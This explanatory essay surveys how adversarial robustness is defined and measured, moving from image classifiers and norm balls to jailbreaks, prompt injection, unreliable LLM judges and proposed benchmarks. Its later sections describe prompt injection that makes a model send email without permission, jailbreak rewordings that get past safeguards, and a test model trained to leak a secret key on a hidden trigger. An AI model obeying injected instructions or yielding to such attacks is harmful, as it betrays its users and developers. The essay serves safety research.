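If people give an image different labels, researchers need a rule for whether it has a true label. Brown and colleagues required unanimity, Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement, and SCOOTER's definition uses the most common label. If six out of ten people see a lion and four see a golden retriever, the image counts as a lion only under SCOOTER's rule.

Requiring raters to be unanimous becomes stricter as their number grows. If each rater independently accepts an image with probability 0.9, three raters all accept it 73% of the time, but ten all accept it only 35% of the time. Adding raters would then make the same classifier harder to break, because fewer images would count. The choice of rule hardly matters for easy images, such as those in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, where individual raters chose the expected category at least 99.7% of the time.

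Disagreement also limits how well any classifier can score. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, even a classifier that always gave the majority label would have matched only about 88% of individual choices, so the classifiers' scores are better compared with that limit than with 100%.

### Comparing accuracy curves

People's accuracy falls gradually as a change to an image grows, so any single limit on the size of the change is somewhat arbitrary. In 2022, Borji proposed comparing people and models over the whole range, by altering images by increasing amounts and plotting the accuracy of both against the size of the change. The usual tests cover only the first part of this curve, where people notice nothing. Borji drew hypothetical curves to illustrate the proposal and did not measure them.

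If a model's curve falls below the human one, the model fails on images that people can still recognise. A curve above the human one is harder to interpret, because the model may be using details that people miss or keeping a label that the image no longer supports. Borji does not want models to copy human mistakes, and would use experts or physical measurements to determine the true label.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which six people sorted photographs covered with geometric patterns into ten categories. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, so if a model does much worse, the reason is not that the pictures were unrecognisable.

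In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), Borji looked for the opposite failure, using an attack that changes an image by at least a given L2 distance while keeping the model's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model still gave the original label to every image at a distance of about 16, but a second network recognised only 48.5% of them. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. The second network was a stand-in for people, but it can make mistakes that people would not. A pilot study with five people also found a gap between their answers and the model's.

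When Borji replaced the attack's changes with random noise of the same L2 size, the second network's accuracy fell to about 15%. The height of an accuracy curve therefore depends on the kind of change as well as its size. Angle is a natural scale for rotations, but rotations, recolouring and pixel noise have no common scale. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of change avoids this problem, but people then have to label images at every level of every curve.

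## Defining robustness by what the attacker wants

An attacker may not need two images to be similar, even if people agree that they are. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, without mentioning similarity. Under this definition, whether the attacker has to stay close to a starting input depends on the application.

### Five kinds of constraint

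Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match without permission |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to people | Getting past a face recognition camera while guards watch |
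| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Sending spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

The person streaming the fight has to get past a program that compares the stream with the original. Viewers will accept a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can see the fight. In the camera example, people banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards would take for an ordinary uncovered face. Without guards, they could wear anything, so the attack would be unconstrained.

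For the first row, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from a different input, although going unnoticed often helps, for instance by delaying discovery.

### Crops and synonyms

A crop preserves the content as long as the part the attacker needs stays in the frame. Suppose someone wants to re-upload a banned photograph to harass the person it shows. The person has to be recognisable, but it doesn't matter if viewers can tell the picture was cropped.

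Defining robustness by the attacker's goal helps with the earlier problem of allowed crops that contain no bird. An attacker who needs the bird to be visible has no use for those crops, so the definition excludes them. Someone still has to decide which of the other crops show enough of the bird.

A spammer needs readers to get the message but usually has no original wording to preserve, so they can swap synonyms, rewrite the whole email or send the text as a picture. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter built to catch deliberate misspellings of words typical of spam. Readers understand these misspellings, though they are not synonyms. A filter with certified robustness to synonym substitution could therefore miss much of what spammers send.

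The attacker's goal also determines which mistakes matter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of malware detection, where the defender may only care about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Robust error, as defined at the start, would count harmless programs flagged as malicious equally.

### The case against norm balls as a security test

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and has to stay in a norm ball around it. The scenarios these papers use as motivation rarely fit those rules. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern to put on it, but could also cover it or knock it over. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little from a number plate that only a computer misreads, because a person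 may review the photograph.

Even under the usual rules, an attacker can submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they reduce accuracy on such images. This attacker would need about 16 attempts on average against the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel compared (93.6% accuracy) and 200 against the best ordinary one (99.5%).

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had managed to break within its L∞ ball. When they changed only background pixels and left the digit clearly readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing lines across the image in random directions caused a misclassification after a median of six attempts.

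Some evidence suggests that real attackers don't use the methods researchers study. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients, as projected gradient descent requires. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work to support the claim that there is no concrete case in network intrusion. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and found that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. This evidence is limited, since victims may not notice or report a subtle attack.

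### Why norm balls may still be useful

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He thought that accuracy on unaltered test images was also a poor guide to security, and that researchers should consider how often an attacker will be present. If a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × accuracy on unaltered images + q × accuracy under attack

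The robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy under attack. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the two models are equally accurate when q is about 7.3%, and the robust model is more accurate when q is higher. This calculation also assumes that the attacker stays inside the norm ball, and the robust model's benefit shrinks if other kinds of attack work.

Small changes are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to attackers. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) says that researchers overemphasise them as a security problem, but that they matter for reliability, for example when a sensor wears out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that a deliberate search can find failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. The paper also treats robustness as a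 measure of how far models are from human abilities, because changes that people hardly notice can ruin a model's accuracy.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend norm balls as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They argue that no formal definition can capture similarity of meaning between any two images. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool it and the classifier at once, and a certificate that relied on it would then be worthless. They also point out that methods for norm balls help certify robustness to other changes, such as rotations.

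They cite evidence that robustness within a norm ball improves robustness to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying that Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but that the best solutions so far did not seem to carry over. The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues partly support both views, since training on L∞ changes helped a lot against a colour attack but very little against one that moves pixels.

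Gilmer and colleagues don't want research on small changes to stop, but they suggest presenting it as a contribution to machine learning in general unless researchers can name a realistic attacker. For security research, they suggest training a model on some content-preserving changes and testing it on others.

### When there is no starting input

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a large language model produce something its developer tried to prevent, such as instructions for building a weapon. This important kind of attack has no starting input, and an attacker who wants the instructions doesn't care what the prompt looks like.

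*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in February 2025, argues that research on attacks against language models is not making progress. A central point of the paper is that a jailbreak needs no limit on how the attacker changes the input, because the model should never give out the instructions the attacker wants, whatever the prompt. Researchers studying image classifiers did need a limit, one that kept the right answer the same, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer too and so is not an interesting attack.

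In symbols, an attack on an image x succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in S(x). A jailbreak succeeds if

h(f(p)) = 1 for some prompt p

where f(p) is the model's response and h is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others. The perturbation set and the original label are gone, but we now need a definition of h. Looking only at the response may not be enough. If a prompt contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the response is harmful, but the attacker has gained nothing.

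Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and never for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

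Other attacks on language models have goals that are easier to check. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, for example to make it send an email without permission. A program can check whether the model sent the email, so nobody has to decide whether a text is harmful. The input is still hard to limit, because the attacker can write the instructions in any way.

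### Judging free-form outputs

Most studies of jailbreaks use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Judges can also be attacked. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful responses as the judge.

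*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. A model being tested could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the judge.

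*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a group that includes Leo Schwinn, reports even worse results. The group attacked four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. By contrast, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that one of those judges, Llama Guard 3, agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 responses.

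The choice of responses probably explains much of this difference. People in the larger study labelled only responses that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easily classified plain refusals. Its results therefore show how judges perform on difficult cases, not on everything a model writes. But the difficult cases matter most for measuring attacks, because they are the ones researchers would report as successes.

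Attacks that make many attempts can benefit from a judge's mistakes even if they weren't designed to. One attack in the study sampled up to 10,000 responses to a single request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would flag about ten of these even if all 10,000 were harmless. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful. For example, an 80% success rate becomes 24% if people confirm only 30% of the flagged responses. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected one. The correction does not account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

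Human labels also depend on what counts as a failure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled a response harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. An attacker who wants to build a weapon needs working instructions, but Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge find it hard to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

### Simpler problems or realistic ones

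Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that current tests confuse what a model ought to refuse with whether an attack can change its behaviour. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, but a model that its developer never trained to avoid this may do it without any attack.

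The paper recommends studying narrower problems that are easy to measure. Researchers could test whether an attack can make a model use certain slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and test whether an attack can obtain the key. They would know in advance that a successful prompt exists, so they could not mistake a weak attack's failure for robustness. The paper also calls for more work on open models and for shared public rankings, because companies can change their closed models at any time.

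Rando and colleagues also want well-defined problems, but only for research that aims at scientific understanding. For security research, they think showing that a model can produce dangerous content is worthwhile even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. They are also less confident that good simple problems exist. They think jailbreaks have no meaningful limit comparable to a norm ball, and that a standard toy problem for prompt injection is inherently hard to create.

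The two papers also differ on proxy goals, such as making a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues recommend these goals because they let researchers compare attack methods without a judge. Rando and colleagues describe them as a workaround and point out that good attacks are hard to find even with such a goal.

The main risk of simpler problems, which Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, is that solving them may not help with real ones. People have found simple rewordings that automated attacks missed, and these get past the safeguards of most leading models. The history of norm balls supports this concern, since the MNIST model that withstood pixel attacks failed when someone drew a line across the digit. The secret-key test seems well suited to comparing attack methods, but a model that keeps its key secret could still give instructions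 for a weapon.

Another option is to limit the attacker's effort instead of the input. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures how much computing an attack needs to succeed on half of all harmful requests. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an attack based on ready-made prompt templates needed an average of 22.8 trillion calculations per request, while one based on gradients needed 399.7 trillion, so an attacker who only wants the output would choose the templates.

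The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing against this model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Much of the increase comes from the larger model's size rather than greater resistance to attack. It has 14 times as many parameters, and the computing needed to run a model rises roughly in proportion. The study also used a general chat model as its judge, the type that performed inconsistently in Gao's test.

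Companies have to decide whether to release models despite these uncertainties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that robustness tests provide only partial assurance, and calls for clearer guidance on how to use their results when deciding which risks to accept.

### Where similarity still matters for language models

Similarity still matters when the right answer depends on the input. If two wordings of a factual question mean the same thing, a model should give the same answer to both. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies equivalent rewordings that make a model give false or unsupported answers. The paraphrase tests of guard models described earlier rely on the same idea.

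The same applies to models that accept images. If someone asks what bird a photograph shows, a crop that keeps the bird should not change the answer. If an attacker instead uses an image to obtain forbidden instructions, the image does not have to resemble any original. An attacker might also post an altered photograph so that other people's AI models describe it wrongly. The photograph has to look genuine to the people who see it, but they have no original to compare it with, so even a large change can work.
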